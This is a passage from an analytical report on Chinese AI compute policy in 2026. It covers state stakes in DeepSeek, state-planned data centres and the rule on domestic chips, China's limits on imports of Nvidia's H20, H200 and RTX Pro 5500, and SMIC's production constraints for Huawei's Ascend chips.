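The table generally covers only the listed parent company, so it counts golden shares in a subsidiary as zero. Cheng and Lim write in a footnote that state-backed shareholders control iFlytek and the insurer Ping An, but in the main text they call the state a non-controlling shareholder in both. The list predates the current AI labs, so it includes neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot.

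Their broad finding that the state rarely needs a majority stake still holds despite these problems. Their description of regulation as mainly a matter of incentives is less convincing for chatbots, because although subsidies may persuade a lab to move to Hangzhou, the CAC can keep its service off the market.

### Is DeepSeek a national champion?

TNW took the opposite view in May, arguing that DeepSeek was turning from a self-funded outsider into a "state-backed national champion". It suggested that a state investor could bring government customers and protection from regulators, but might expect political alignment in return and perhaps less openness about models.

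TNW wrote when the Big Fund seemed about to lead the round, and the part of its argument that relied on this no longer holds. The second round makes the rest more plausible. China Mobile and China Telecom are potential customers as well as shareholders, and some of the chip companies that invested could become suppliers to DeepSeek, which already uses Huawei's chips. 杨 reports that DeepSeek looked for investors whose businesses could work with its own. These ties don't show that officials decide what the lab researches.

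The two views conflict less than they seem to, because most of the companies on the science ministry's list were private. The government can promote a firm as a national champion and expect it to serve national goals while the founder keeps control, and DeepSeek increasingly fits that description. No evidence has surfaced that the state has gained control, such as a veto, a board seat or a change of plan that Liang had resisted.

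Ownership is also a poor measure of the state's total influence. Without owning any shares, the authorities can regulate DeepSeek's chatbot, influence which chips it buys and reportedly limit its staff's travel. A small stake adds little to those powers, though it makes the fund a formal shareholder and gives it a share of any profits.

Some labs resist state shareholders for fear of losing business abroad. Cheng and Lim lend this concern some support by suggesting that the government keeps its stakes low partly to spare companies scrutiny from foreign regulators, especially American ones.

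Having no state shareholder gives a lab only limited protection, however. Cheng and Lim's table lists no state equity in Huawei, yet the United States has sanctioned it. Washington's October ban on Chinese AI in federal civilian agencies did not exempt privately owned labs. A state shareholder probably matters more to foreign companies, which may check who owns a supplier and choose another. But no one has published figures on contracts lost this way, and labs that want to keep control have their own reasons to stress the danger.

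DeepSeek has reportedly hired CITIC Securities, one of its new shareholders, to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, and plans to begin the process before the end of 2026. A listing would end the five-year lock-up early and require DeepSeek to publish a prospectus, which should show whether the AI fund has any rights beyond its ordinary vote.

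## State-planned data centres and the exclusion of foreign chips

China Mobile and China Telecom, which bought shares in DeepSeek in October 2026, also run data centres and rent out computing power as part of a large state effort to supply compute directly. The central government chooses where the biggest clusters go, and local governments subsidise construction and rents. Since late 2025, officials have reportedly required state-funded centres to use Chinese AI chips.

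### Eastern Data, Western Computing

In 2022, the NDRC began a programme to build data centres in the west for users in the east. *The Development of AI Architecture in China* (Agarwal, 2026) lists eight hubs and ten clusters, with western hubs in Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Ningxia, Gansu and Sichuan. According to Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres*, the western centres take work that can wait, such as backups and offline analysis, while those in the east handle urgent jobs.

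Western regions often generate more wind and solar power than anyone can use, and the programme has since acquired the second purpose of absorbing this surplus. Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?*, finds that the energy plan of June 2026 treats computing this way. This helps the power companies, but AI labs would not necessarily choose sites with spare electricity.

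### Linking the centres

The industry ministry, MIIT, wants to join these scattered centres into one network. Its *Action Plan for Computing Power Interconnection* (2025) calls for common standards by 2026 and for standardised links between public computing resources nationwide by 2028.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under MIIT, describes the design in its *Research Report on Intelligent Computing Services* (2026). Each pool of chips gets an identifier that records its location and specifications. A gateway receives a customer's job, and scheduling software sends it to a suitable pool. The customer pays for the finished job or the compute used and doesn't need to know which chips ran it.

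A national marketplace already offers more than 2,000 computing products and has over 10,000 business users, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026). Scheduling is harder, because developers often have to rewrite code to move a model from one maker's chip to another's, and Chinese centres use more than ten kinds of chip. Tencent's cloud chief, Tang Daosheng, told the *China Securities Journal* (2026) that distance also wastes resources when the chips are in the north and the data is in the south.

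Faster and cheaper lines help with the second problem. Fang Lei, chairman of the computing company DataCanvas, told the same newspaper that renting a 100-gigabit line between Jinan and Beijing now costs 200,000 to 300,000 yuan a year, down from perhaps more than a million two years earlier. Training depends far more than inference on fast links between chips, so the network seems better suited to many separate inference jobs, though Fang thinks linked centres can also support large-scale training.

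In June 2026, Bloomberg's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026) described a draft plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan on the network over five years. China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of the centres, and government bonds and state funds would supply most of the money. Chinese companies would provide at least 80 per cent of the technology. Bloomberg's sources were unnamed and warned that details could change.

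Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) pointed out that officials had projected the same sum in January 2025. That objection doesn't apply to the 80 per cent share, for which Bloomberg's sources remain the only evidence. The sum comes to about 59 billion dollars a year, far less than the 725 billion that large US companies planned to spend in 2026, though the Chinese figure leaves out private firms such as Alibaba.

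### State clouds and vouchers

China Telecom's cloud business, Tianyi, had revenue of 113.9 billion yuan in 2024, more than Alibaba's cloud business, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025). Cloud revenue includes ordinary storage and hosting, and Alibaba still leads in AI cloud services. China Mobile has contracted for AI data centres with more than 7 gigawatts of capacity, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). This probably includes sites it has not yet built.

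City governments give small companies vouchers to rent compute in data centres. Agarwal puts their typical value in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen at 140,000 to 200,000 dollars. 廉 (2026) reports in the official statistics newspaper that Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, sets aside 50 million yuan a year for vouchers.

DataCanvas's prices give an idea of what a voucher can buy. It charges 18 yuan for an hour of computing at 312 trillion operations a second, the rating of Nvidia's older A100 chip:

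- 140,000 dollars ≈ 940,000 yuan, which buys about 52,000 hours
- 52,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 6 × 10²² operations

Even if the chips ran at full speed, which they never do, that is about 1 per cent of the compute needed to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. Hohhot's entire annual budget would cover about half of such a run. Vouchers can pay for adapting an existing model or running a small service, but training large models takes far more.

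### The rule on domestic chips

On 5 November 2025, Reuters' *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* reported that new data centres with any state funding could use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove installed foreign chips or cancel planned purchases of them. Officials would decide case by case on projects further along.

The report relied on two unnamed people, who did not identify the agency behind the order and did not know whether it applied nationwide or only in some provinces. One described a private company's project in a northwestern province. The project had received state money and was going to use Nvidia chips, but the company suspended it before construction began.

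If officials apply the rule as described, it will affect far more than state-owned centres. Reuters reviewed government tenders and found more than $100 billion in state funding for AI data centres since 2021. It also reported that most Chinese data centres had received some state funding. A private company that accepts a construction grant could therefore lose the right to install Nvidia chips.

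No agency has published the order. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025), an entry in a database of trade measures, lists it as in force, but only records the same November report, without separate confirmation. MIIT's five-year plan for the information and communications sector, published in September 2026, only calls for more effort to adapt data centres to domestic chips. Bloomberg's 80 per cent figure is also looser than a complete ban, possibly because the network would include older centres that already have Nvidia hardware. The policy's direction is well supported, but how strictly officials enforce it is unknown.

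Private firms' purchases for their own centres come under separate, also largely informal, limits on chip imports.

### Cheaper power for Chinese chips

A day before the Reuters report, the *Financial Times* reported that local governments were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. According to Harici's *China offers deep energy subsidies to boost domestic AI chip industry*, the subsidies applied in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, and centres with foreign chips did not qualify. Companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent faced higher power costs because most Chinese chips are less efficient, and several technology groups had complained to officials. The account again depends on unnamed sources.

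Experts cited in the report estimated that Chinese chips need 30 to 50 per cent more electricity than Nvidia's H20 to produce the same number of tokens. If a job costs 100 yuan in electricity on an H20, it costs 130 to 150 yuan on a Chinese chip, but only 65 to 75 yuan after the full subsidy. A cut of about a third would cancel out the disadvantage, so the most generous provinces are paying companies to switch. But the subsidy doesn't cover the time engineers spend adapting software, or the extra chips a company needs when each one is slower.

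### What 9,800 exaflops means

One exaflops is a billion billion (10¹⁸) operations a second. Chinese agencies publish the total rated speed of the country's AI hardware as "intelligent computing capacity". MIIT's plan gives the figures for 2025 and 2030. The March figure is from China Daily's *China to accelerate construction of computing power network* (2026), which quotes the NDRC, and the June figure is from MIIT.

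| Date | AI computing capacity (exaflops) |
|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 1,590 |
| March 2026 | 1,882 |
| June 2026 | 2,185 |
| 2030 (target) | 9,800 |

The target is less ambitious than it looks, because capacity grew by 177 per cent in the year to June 2026 and needs to grow by only about 40 per cent a year after that.

Foreign reports often pair the target with a planned investment of 532 billion dollars, as OODA Loop's *China targets fourfold boost in AI computing capacity by 2030* does. The original figure is 3.8 trillion yuan, which eHangzhou's *China to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure by 2030* (2026) converts to 566 billion dollars, closer to the 2026 exchange rate. It covers investment by telecom carriers and large internet companies in all information infrastructure, including mobile networks and fibre, not just AI. The same companies invested 3.7 trillion yuan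 in the previous five years, so the planned total is almost unchanged, though more of it may go to AI.

The capacity figures are also ambiguous, because an owner can truthfully report more than one figure for the same system. AI chips can calculate with 16-, 8- or 4-bit numbers, and they work faster with shorter, less precise ones. A Huawei system of 1,024 chips displayed in Shanghai in July 2026 delivers 1 exaflops with 8-bit numbers and 2 exaflops with 4-bit numbers, as 杨 (2026) reports in *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代*.

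MIIT's plan does not state which number format its 9,800-exaflop target uses. At the H100's 8-bit speed, the target would equal about 4.9 million H100s. The H100 is half as fast with 16-bit numbers, so the target would equal about 9.9 million if the ministry means that format. The June figures imply that China had about 790 exaflops in mid-2025, so the total must have doubled in six months, during a year in which Tencent complained that it could not buy enough chips. Some of that increase may come from a change in how capacity is counted, such as a switch to a different number format.

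Even a total in a single format would include chips that cannot work together. A thousand chips spread over twenty small centres mostly cannot train a large model that the same number could train in one well-connected cluster. The totals also include unused chips.

### Idle centres and scarce chips

Local governments and investors started more than 500 AI data centre projects in 2023 and 2024, according to EMARKETER's *From boom to bust*. A project manager told Reuters (2025) that many built without checking what the market needed because they expected government bodies and state companies to rent the capacity. Officials also had career reasons to build. State investment in the centres rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024, by Reuters' count of procurement documents. More than 100 projects were then cancelled in eighteen months, compared with 11 in all of 2023.

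Mixed chips and poor software probably put off AI labs more than the data centres' distance from customers, which analysts often blame. The shift in demand from training to inference, for which many centres had not planned, probably did too. Some western centres missed the government's target of a 20-millisecond delay, but a delay matters much less for a chatbot that takes seconds to write an answer than for financial trading.

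Estimates of unused capacity vary widely, partly because they measure different things. The earliest estimate below appeared in The Star's *Tech war* (2024). The second is from *MIT Technology Review*, as reported in AIwire's *China’s Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025). The third is from Reuters, and the last two are from the *China Securities Journal*.

| Published | In use | What the figure covers | Origin |
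|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | under 5% | ordinary processors in privately held servers | State Information Centre |
| March 2025 | as little as 20% | newly built computing resources | Chinese media |
| July 2025 | 20–30% | data centres | four unnamed sources |
| June 2026 | under 60% | AI computing centres, on average | head of Infinigence |
| June 2026 | rarely above 20% | chips that a typical customer has rented | chairman of DataCanvas |

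The first figure covers ordinary processors, so it doesn't measure how much AI chips are used. The last concerns customers who rent a chip for a month and use it for a few days, which can happen even in a centre where every chip is rented. Infinigence and DataCanvas both sell services that promise to make better use of idle chips, so both have a commercial interest in saying that chips sit idle.

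Demand has grown. Chinese AI services processed 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, up from 100 billion in early 2024, according to the National Data Administration. Tencent's capital spending rose only 3 per cent in 2025, below its plan, and its president blamed the shortage of chips. Data centre use has therefore probably risen since mid-2025, although the table can't prove it. But a company that needs thousands of fast, well-connected chips gains little from a half-empty centre with a few hundred older ones, so some centres can stay underused while companies are still short of chips.

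In 2025 the NDRC tried to stop the overbuilding by tightening scrutiny of new projects and barring local governments from taking part in small ones. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that developers would also need a signed customer and a minimum rate of use.

### Who uses state compute

No agency publishes a breakdown of users, but some users of individual centres are known. The centre in Lichuan, a mountain city in Hubei, serves tourism, local government and a satellite company next door (Xiong, 2026, *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities*). Shanghai's regional platform supplies universities and research institutes with computing for drug screening and astrophysics, according to CAICT, and Shenzhen's finds spare chips for animation studios. DataCanvas's customers include students who spend a few hundred yuan. Users like these can work with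 modest or mixed hardware, and the vouchers and the national marketplace suit them.

Large companies use the planned hubs too. Langfang, an hour from Beijing, has 36 data centres whose customers include Huawei and JD.com. Ma suggests that the big technology firms may rely on state-backed centres as much as on their own, which could help explain why the top US firms outspend China's four largest by about eight to one on AI infrastructure. Limited chip supply is a simpler explanation for at least part of the gap, since Tencent says it had the money but could not get the chips.

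Labs that train the largest models have gained least so far, because they need big clusters of identical chips rather than access to many small centres. In its plan, MIIT promises clusters of 10,000 and of 100,000 chips or more, and the server maker Sugon exhibited an all-Chinese design for a 100,000-chip cluster in July 2026. If the state builds such clusters with domestic chips, labs will have to make their training software run on those chips before they can use the clusters.

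## China's limits on imports of Nvidia's H20 and H200

The reported ban on foreign chips covers data centres with state funding. A private company that wants Nvidia chips for its own data centre needs the Chinese government's approval to import them, which officials often give or refuse informally. For most of 2026, the need for this approval limited supplies of Nvidia's H200 more than US export controls did.

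### The H20 in 2025

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the US rules of October 2023, but in April 2025 the Trump administration stopped its sale to China. Three months later, the administration assured Nvidia that shipments could resume, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (2025).

On 31 July 2025 the CAC announced that it had summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had a "backdoor", a hidden function that could let someone track the chip or switch it off remotely. The concern had some basis, because US lawmakers had proposed that exported AI chips report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. In August, Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20, especially for government work. In September, the *Financial Times* reported that the CAC had told large technology firms to stop buying the RTX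 Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China.

The CAC made only the summons public. The advice against buying is known from unnamed sources.

The H20 is slow at computation but has fast memory, which suits it to inference. Inference is also where Chinese chips can most easily replace Nvidia's, so the H20 competed directly with them.

### Permission from two governments

In December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. The decision followed a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In January 2026, the United States began to review H200 export applications one by one, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and they travel to China through the United States, which collects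 a 25 per cent tariff.

By May, Washington had licensed H200 sales to about ten buyers, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and JD.com (Tom's Hardware, *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*). China's NDRC still had to approve each purchase. On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee that "very few" H200s had shipped under the licences (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

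That month, The Information reported that Chinese officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. The first sizeable deliveries followed in August. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips and that a few other companies could soon get similar shipments. By early November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, according to another Reuters report, carried by AsiaOne as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

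| | Number of H200s | Reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed by the United States | up to 100,000 for each buyer, about ten buyers | May and August |
| Chinese approvals expected | fewer than 200,000 in total | July |
| Delivered to mainland China | about 10,000 each for several internet companies | August and November |
| Waiting in Hong Kong | about 600,000 | November |

If all ten buyers had the same limit, the US was willing to allow the sale of up to a million chips, and China less than a fifth of that. Kessler's testimony and Nvidia's sales figures are on the record, but the information about the Chinese side comes from unnamed sources.

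### The chips in Hong Kong

Two people familiar with the matter gave Reuters the figure of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. China's official AI computing capacity in June 2026 was equal to between 1.1 and 2.2 million H200s, depending on the number format the ministry uses. The chips in Hong Kong would add between a quarter and a half to that total.

Hong Kong lies outside mainland China's customs border. Regulators told companies that they could use their H200s there, and the US licences allow it. But the city lacks suitable data centres and spare electricity, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia was "stuck" with half a million chips*. Nvidia rates the H200 at up to 700 watts, so 600,000 of them would draw up to 420 megawatts, excluding cooling and the rest of the servers.

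It is unclear who owns the chips in Hong Kong. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is 80,000 chips, which is consistent with reports that several companies received about 10,000 each. The chips in Hong Kong would be worth $18 billion at the same price, so customers had probably not paid for most of them. In August, Nvidia reportedly held about 500,000 H200s that it had built largely for China, and many of the chips in Hong Kong may have come from that stock.

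Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips in this family to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent.

The missing Chinese approvals are an obvious possible reason, but Nvidia was also under pressure in the United States. The US Commerce Department had announced new limits on Chinese firms' use of chips abroad the day before. By 22 November, Nvidia's board had taken direct charge of export compliance, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that day that he wanted to know who at the company had overseen it (Global Times, *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress*, 2026). Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, spoke of national security "making major changes in our marketplace" (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia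 Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026).

Huang, who had resigned earlier in November, returned as chief executive on the 23rd. In *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026), the consultant George Chen predicts that Nvidia will be stricter about compliance to avoid looking too close to China. Nvidia might therefore not ship the chips even if Beijing approved large imports.

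### Foreign chips for training, domestic chips for inference

The Information reported that Chinese officials wanted companies to use the approved H200s for training and to favour Chinese processors for inference.

Chinese chips can't yet match the H200 for training, particularly when the H200 runs Nvidia's software. Weak chips or unreliable software can hold up an entire training run. In inference, a slow chip delays only the answers it is working on, so a company can make up for slower chips by buying more of them.

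A company allowed to use foreign chips only for training has to buy Chinese ones to run its models for users. This guarantees Chinese chipmakers a market that grows as these companies gain users, without their having to beat Nvidia. The chipmakers can spend the revenue on better designs, while their customers' engineers get used to writing software for Chinese hardware.

How much training does an allocation of 10,000 chips allow? The earlier example of a model with 100 billion parameters needed 6 × 10²⁴ operations. An H200 is rated at about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and 40 per cent of that is a reasonable guess for a well-run cluster:

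- speed of the cluster: 10,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second
- training time: 6 × 10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 1.5 million seconds, or about 17 days

So ByteDance or Tencent could train a model of that size in under three weeks. A model that needed ten times as much compute would occupy all 10,000 chips for almost six months, leaving none for experiments. The allocation helps a company keep its research going but is too small to support a much larger programme on its own.

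The rule would also be hard to enforce. An H200 can run a chatbot as easily as it can train one, and an official would have to inspect a company's workloads to know which it was doing. None of the reports describes how officials check this. Even a company that followed the rule could move its training to the new H200s and use its older Nvidia chips for inference.

### Grey-market prices

Some chips reach the mainland without large-scale approval. Three people told Reuters that intermediaries had shipped small quantities by indirect routes. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s was on offer for more than 6 million yuan (about 900,000 dollars), roughly three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which US rules bar from China, were on offer for more than 20 million yuan.

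These prices come from one person, and EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) notes that the H200 figure was a quote, not a confirmed sale. It also cites a university's procurement result from 21 October, which lists two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each. The quoted server price works out to 750,000 yuan per chip. That price includes other expensive parts, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the gap suggests that some buyers pay much less than the highest quotes.

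High prices make import approval valuable. If a licensed server costs about what a grey-market one did a year earlier, an approved company saves 4 million yuan per server, or up to 5 billion yuan on 10,000 chips. Companies without approval have to pay the higher price, rent computing capacity, or use other hardware.

### The RTX Pro 5500

In September 2026, Chinese officials considered whether to let companies buy another Nvidia product, the RTX Pro 5500. This graphics card for powerful office computers is much weaker than the chips in large AI clusters, and some industry executives expected it to escape US export restrictions. The industry ministry, MIIT, asked companies including ByteDance and Alibaba how many they planned to buy, and told some companies that the government intended to approve the purchases, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China may let ByteDance, Alibaba buy new Nvidia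 chips* (2026). The Information first reported the story, citing two unnamed people, and Reuters could not immediately verify it. The News International interpreted the request as an easing of earlier import curbs in *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to purchase new Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* (2026).

Within a month, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million cards at about 11,400 dollars each, for a total of over 35 billion dollars, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026), which cites Reuters. Orders from all Chinese customers exceeded six million cards. Nvidia reportedly can't make more than three million worldwide in 2027, and it told partners they might get only 5 to 10 per cent of what they had requested.

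By early November the orders had reached about 70 billion dollars, and Nvidia expected to deliver only tens of thousands of cards, roughly 1 per cent of the orders, over the following months. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* takes these figures from Bloomberg.

The orders probably exaggerate demand. A buyer who expects to receive a tenth of an order has reason to ask for ten times what it needs, and none of the reports shows that the companies have paid. Still, the orders mark a change from 2025, when Chinese firms showed little interest in the similar RTX Pro 6000D because they hoped Washington would allow stronger chips, according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*. The CAC's reported instruction to stop buying the 6000D must also have reduced demand. A year later, the hope had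 faded, computing power was still scarce, and a different agency was reportedly preparing to approve purchases.

The companies want the new cards mainly for inference, which officials had wanted to reserve for Chinese chips. If the government approves the cards, it is making an exception to its own rule. It may do so because Chinese chipmakers already sell everything they can produce, so imports would not take customers from them for now. The policy would then be a way to protect domestic sales, and officials could loosen it when supply is short and tighten it when supply recovers. Officials may also have decided that approval carried little risk because so few cards would arrive, but 5 per cent of six million is still 300,000 cards.

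Whether China will let the cards in won't be clear until they reach customs. Nvidia planned to send samples in December 2026 and start commercial deliveries in early 2027. The H200 was approved in principle well before any chips arrived.

### Why Beijing limits the imports

The Chinese government has never published its reasons for restricting the H200, and observers have suggested several.

The *Financial Times* report attributes the limits to a desire to protect domestic chipmakers, and this explains more of the evidence than the other proposed motives. It accounts for the split between training and inference, and for the odd instruction to keep chips in Hong Kong, where they would not displace Chinese chips in mainland data centres. It also fits the electricity subsidies for Chinese chips and the reported ban in state-funded centres. Chinese chipmakers had a large market to gain. Sigrid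 Wang of the advisory firm Hutong Research estimates that Nvidia still had 55 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Huang has told investors that Nvidia's share fell from 95 per cent to zero. The two statements may refer to different periods and products, and Huang had an interest in making the damage from export restrictions look large.

Chinese leaders also have good reason to fear that the United States will cut off supply. Within nine months, Washington stopped sales of the H20, allowed them again and then allowed sales of the H200. Nvidia's halt in November 2026 showed again how quickly supply can end. Tan Kong Yam, an economist in Singapore, told Kok and colleagues that China "cannot depend on the goodwill of individual American corporate leaders". The experts quoted in *Global Times*, a state newspaper, also expect American pressure to speed up the move to domestic chips.

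But a company that fears a cut-off would normally stockpile, as Chinese firms did before the 2022 controls, because Washington cannot easily take back a chip that is already running in a mainland data centre. Fear of a cut-off therefore explains why the government wants a domestic industry, but not why it would leave 600,000 finished chips in Hong Kong. To do that, officials must also believe that plentiful Nvidia chips would keep companies from switching to Chinese ones, since each new Nvidia cluster comes with more software written for Nvidia. In practice, acting on that belief means protecting Chinese chipmakers.

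Security concerns explain China's actions in 2025 better than those in 2026. The CAC raised these concerns publicly, and the reported advice singled out government work, where a hidden function would do the most harm. But the CAC has published no evidence of a backdoor, and officials who believed the chips could be tracked or disabled from abroad probably would not have let ByteDance and Tencent train their most important models on them. They may consider the risk acceptable for companies but not for ministries.

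The refusals may also have been a bargaining tactic. The H200 sales came out of trade negotiations between the two governments, and Nvidia and the US Treasury earn nothing from unsold chips. Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20, and four months later Washington offered a chip with almost seven times its computing power. This sequence would encourage anyone who thought that holding out works, but it doesn't prove that holding out caused the offer, because Huang was lobbying for the same outcome. If the refusals were a tactic, it failed in 2026, when Washington did not release the Blackwell chips and tightened its rules in November.

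Protection of domestic chipmakers, driven by distrust of American supply, is the best explanation for the general policy. It does not explain the timing of the August approvals, which the Jerusalem Post attributes to concern that the restrictions were delaying Chinese developers, who were trying to compete with Western models such as Anthropic's Mythos 5. The government seems to let in more chips when it worries about falling behind, and the RTX Pro 5500 fits that pattern too. Published approval figures or minutes of an NDRC decision could disprove this interpretation.

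### What the platform firms obtained

ByteDance and Tencent were the first companies reported to have received H200s in quantity. The evidence that they lobbied for the chips is weaker. The Jerusalem Post's introductory line attributes the approvals to "TikTok pressure" (pressure from ByteDance), but the article describes no request or meeting. Technology groups had complained to officials in 2025 about the electricity costs of Chinese chips, so they probably also complained about a shortage that was holding back their main investments.

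US licensing also helped give large companies priority. The licensed buyers named in the reports are all large, and the NDRC could approve legal purchases only by firms that the United States had already approved. Chinese officials reportedly told DeepSeek and other companies in July that they could get permission to buy chips, but no report up to early November names DeepSeek as having received any.

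The platform firms got about a tenth of the chips their US licences allowed. They could not persuade the government to release the stock in Hong Kong, even though their own customers were waiting for computing power. They are still better placed than smaller companies. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, expects Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu to cope best with the shortage because they invested early in data centres and hardware. Ho considers start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax the most vulnerable, since they would have to rent computing power from their rivals.

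## How Huawei and its rivals compete for SMIC's production

Companies that cannot import Nvidia chips need Chinese ones, and SMIC makes most of the advanced Chinese chips. Supply falls far short of demand. In September 2026 Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, urged suppliers to work faster and produce more, the Chinese business site 虎嗅 reported in *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026). According to the article, Xu expects global AI chip supply to catch up with demand in about 2029, and China's possibly later.

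### From design to finished chip

A company such as Huawei designs a chip's circuits. A foundry, or contract manufacturer, such as SMIC prints many copies of them on a wafer, a silicon disc 30 centimetres across, and cuts the wafer into dies. A memory maker stacks memory dies to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which can feed data to the processor very quickly. A packaging company then mounts the logic dies, which do the calculating, next to the memory on a base of dense wiring.

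China has plenty of chip designers. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, count 15 companies that want SMIC's best production lines. China is also fairly strong in packaging, which foreign chip companies have outsourced there for decades, but it is seriously short of advanced wafers and high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

SMIC lacks extreme ultraviolet machines, so it prints chips with deep ultraviolet light, whose longer wavelength cannot draw the finest lines in one exposure. SMIC splits the pattern over several exposures, which must line up almost perfectly. Each extra exposure takes machine time and can introduce defects. The Taiwanese newspaper *Commercial Times*, cited by TrendForce (2025), expected this method to lower yield and efficiency and make it hard for Huawei to match American chips on cost. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC's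 wafers take about eight months to become finished Ascend chips, while TSMC needs about three months for similar processes, according to Tom's Hardware.

SMIC's most reliable advanced process is N+2, roughly equivalent to what the industry calls 7 nanometres. Its newer N+3 process has a higher transistor density. The research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei phone chip made with N+3 and called it China's most advanced domestic chip manufacturing so far (Bloomberg Government, *China’s Huawei, SMIC Make Progress With Chips, Report Finds*, 2025). But N+3 fits only half as many transistors into a square millimetre as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, reports that the phone chip also remains well behind foreign rivals in efficiency.

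### How yield changes the number of chips

Yield is the share of dies that work. Defects fall fairly evenly across a wafer, so a large die is more likely to contain one. In an example from Epoch AI, if 70 per cent of phone-chip dies of 137 square millimetres work, only about 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies would. Huawei's 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, has two dies of 665 square millimetres, and the Ascend 950 of 2026 has two of 400 square millimetres. At the same defect rate, about 18 per cent of the larger Huawei dies and 35 per cent of the smaller ones would work. Huawei probably switched to smaller dies to get more usable chips from SMIC.

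Suppose SMIC gives Huawei 10,000 wafers a month for the Ascend 950. About 143 dies of that size fit on a wafer, allowing for waste at the round edge:

- dies printed in a year: 10,000 × 12 × 143 ≈ 17 million
- chips if every die worked: 17 million ÷ 2 ≈ 8.6 million
- chips at a yield of 35 per cent: ≈ 3 million
- chips left if packaging ruins a fifth of them: ≈ 2.4 million

| Yield | Finished chips a year |
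|---|---|
| 20% | 1.4 million |
| 35% | 2.4 million |
| 50% | 3.4 million |
| 70% | 4.8 million |

SMIC's yields are not public. TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China’s Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) estimates a yield of about 20 per cent for N+3, the process that Epoch AI expects Huawei to use for the 950. A contributor to the Chinese technology site 钛媒体 puts the 2025 yield for N+2 at just over 50 per cent but cites no source.

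Estimates of the number of wafers differ just as much. *Nikkei Asia* reported in February 2026 that China produced fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers, presumably per month, and wanted to reach 100,000 in one to two years (KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*). *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates SMIC's capacity at 45,000 a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Capacity can exceed current output, but probably not by enough to explain the whole difference.

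SMIC makes phone chips on the same advanced lines as AI chips. Phone chips are a better business for SMIC because they have smaller dies and better yields. Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's phone business, has acknowledged that China's advanced production cannot meet demand for both phone and AI chips.

### The memory shortage

Even 10,000 wafers a month at a 20 per cent yield would be almost enough for the 1.5 million Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei's production is limited more by its supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies bought about 13 million HBM stacks, mostly from Samsung, before US controls took effect at the end of 2024. Samsung shipped seven million of those in the month between the rule's announcement and its enforcement, according to Patel and colleagues. At eight stacks per 910C, the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips,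 and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

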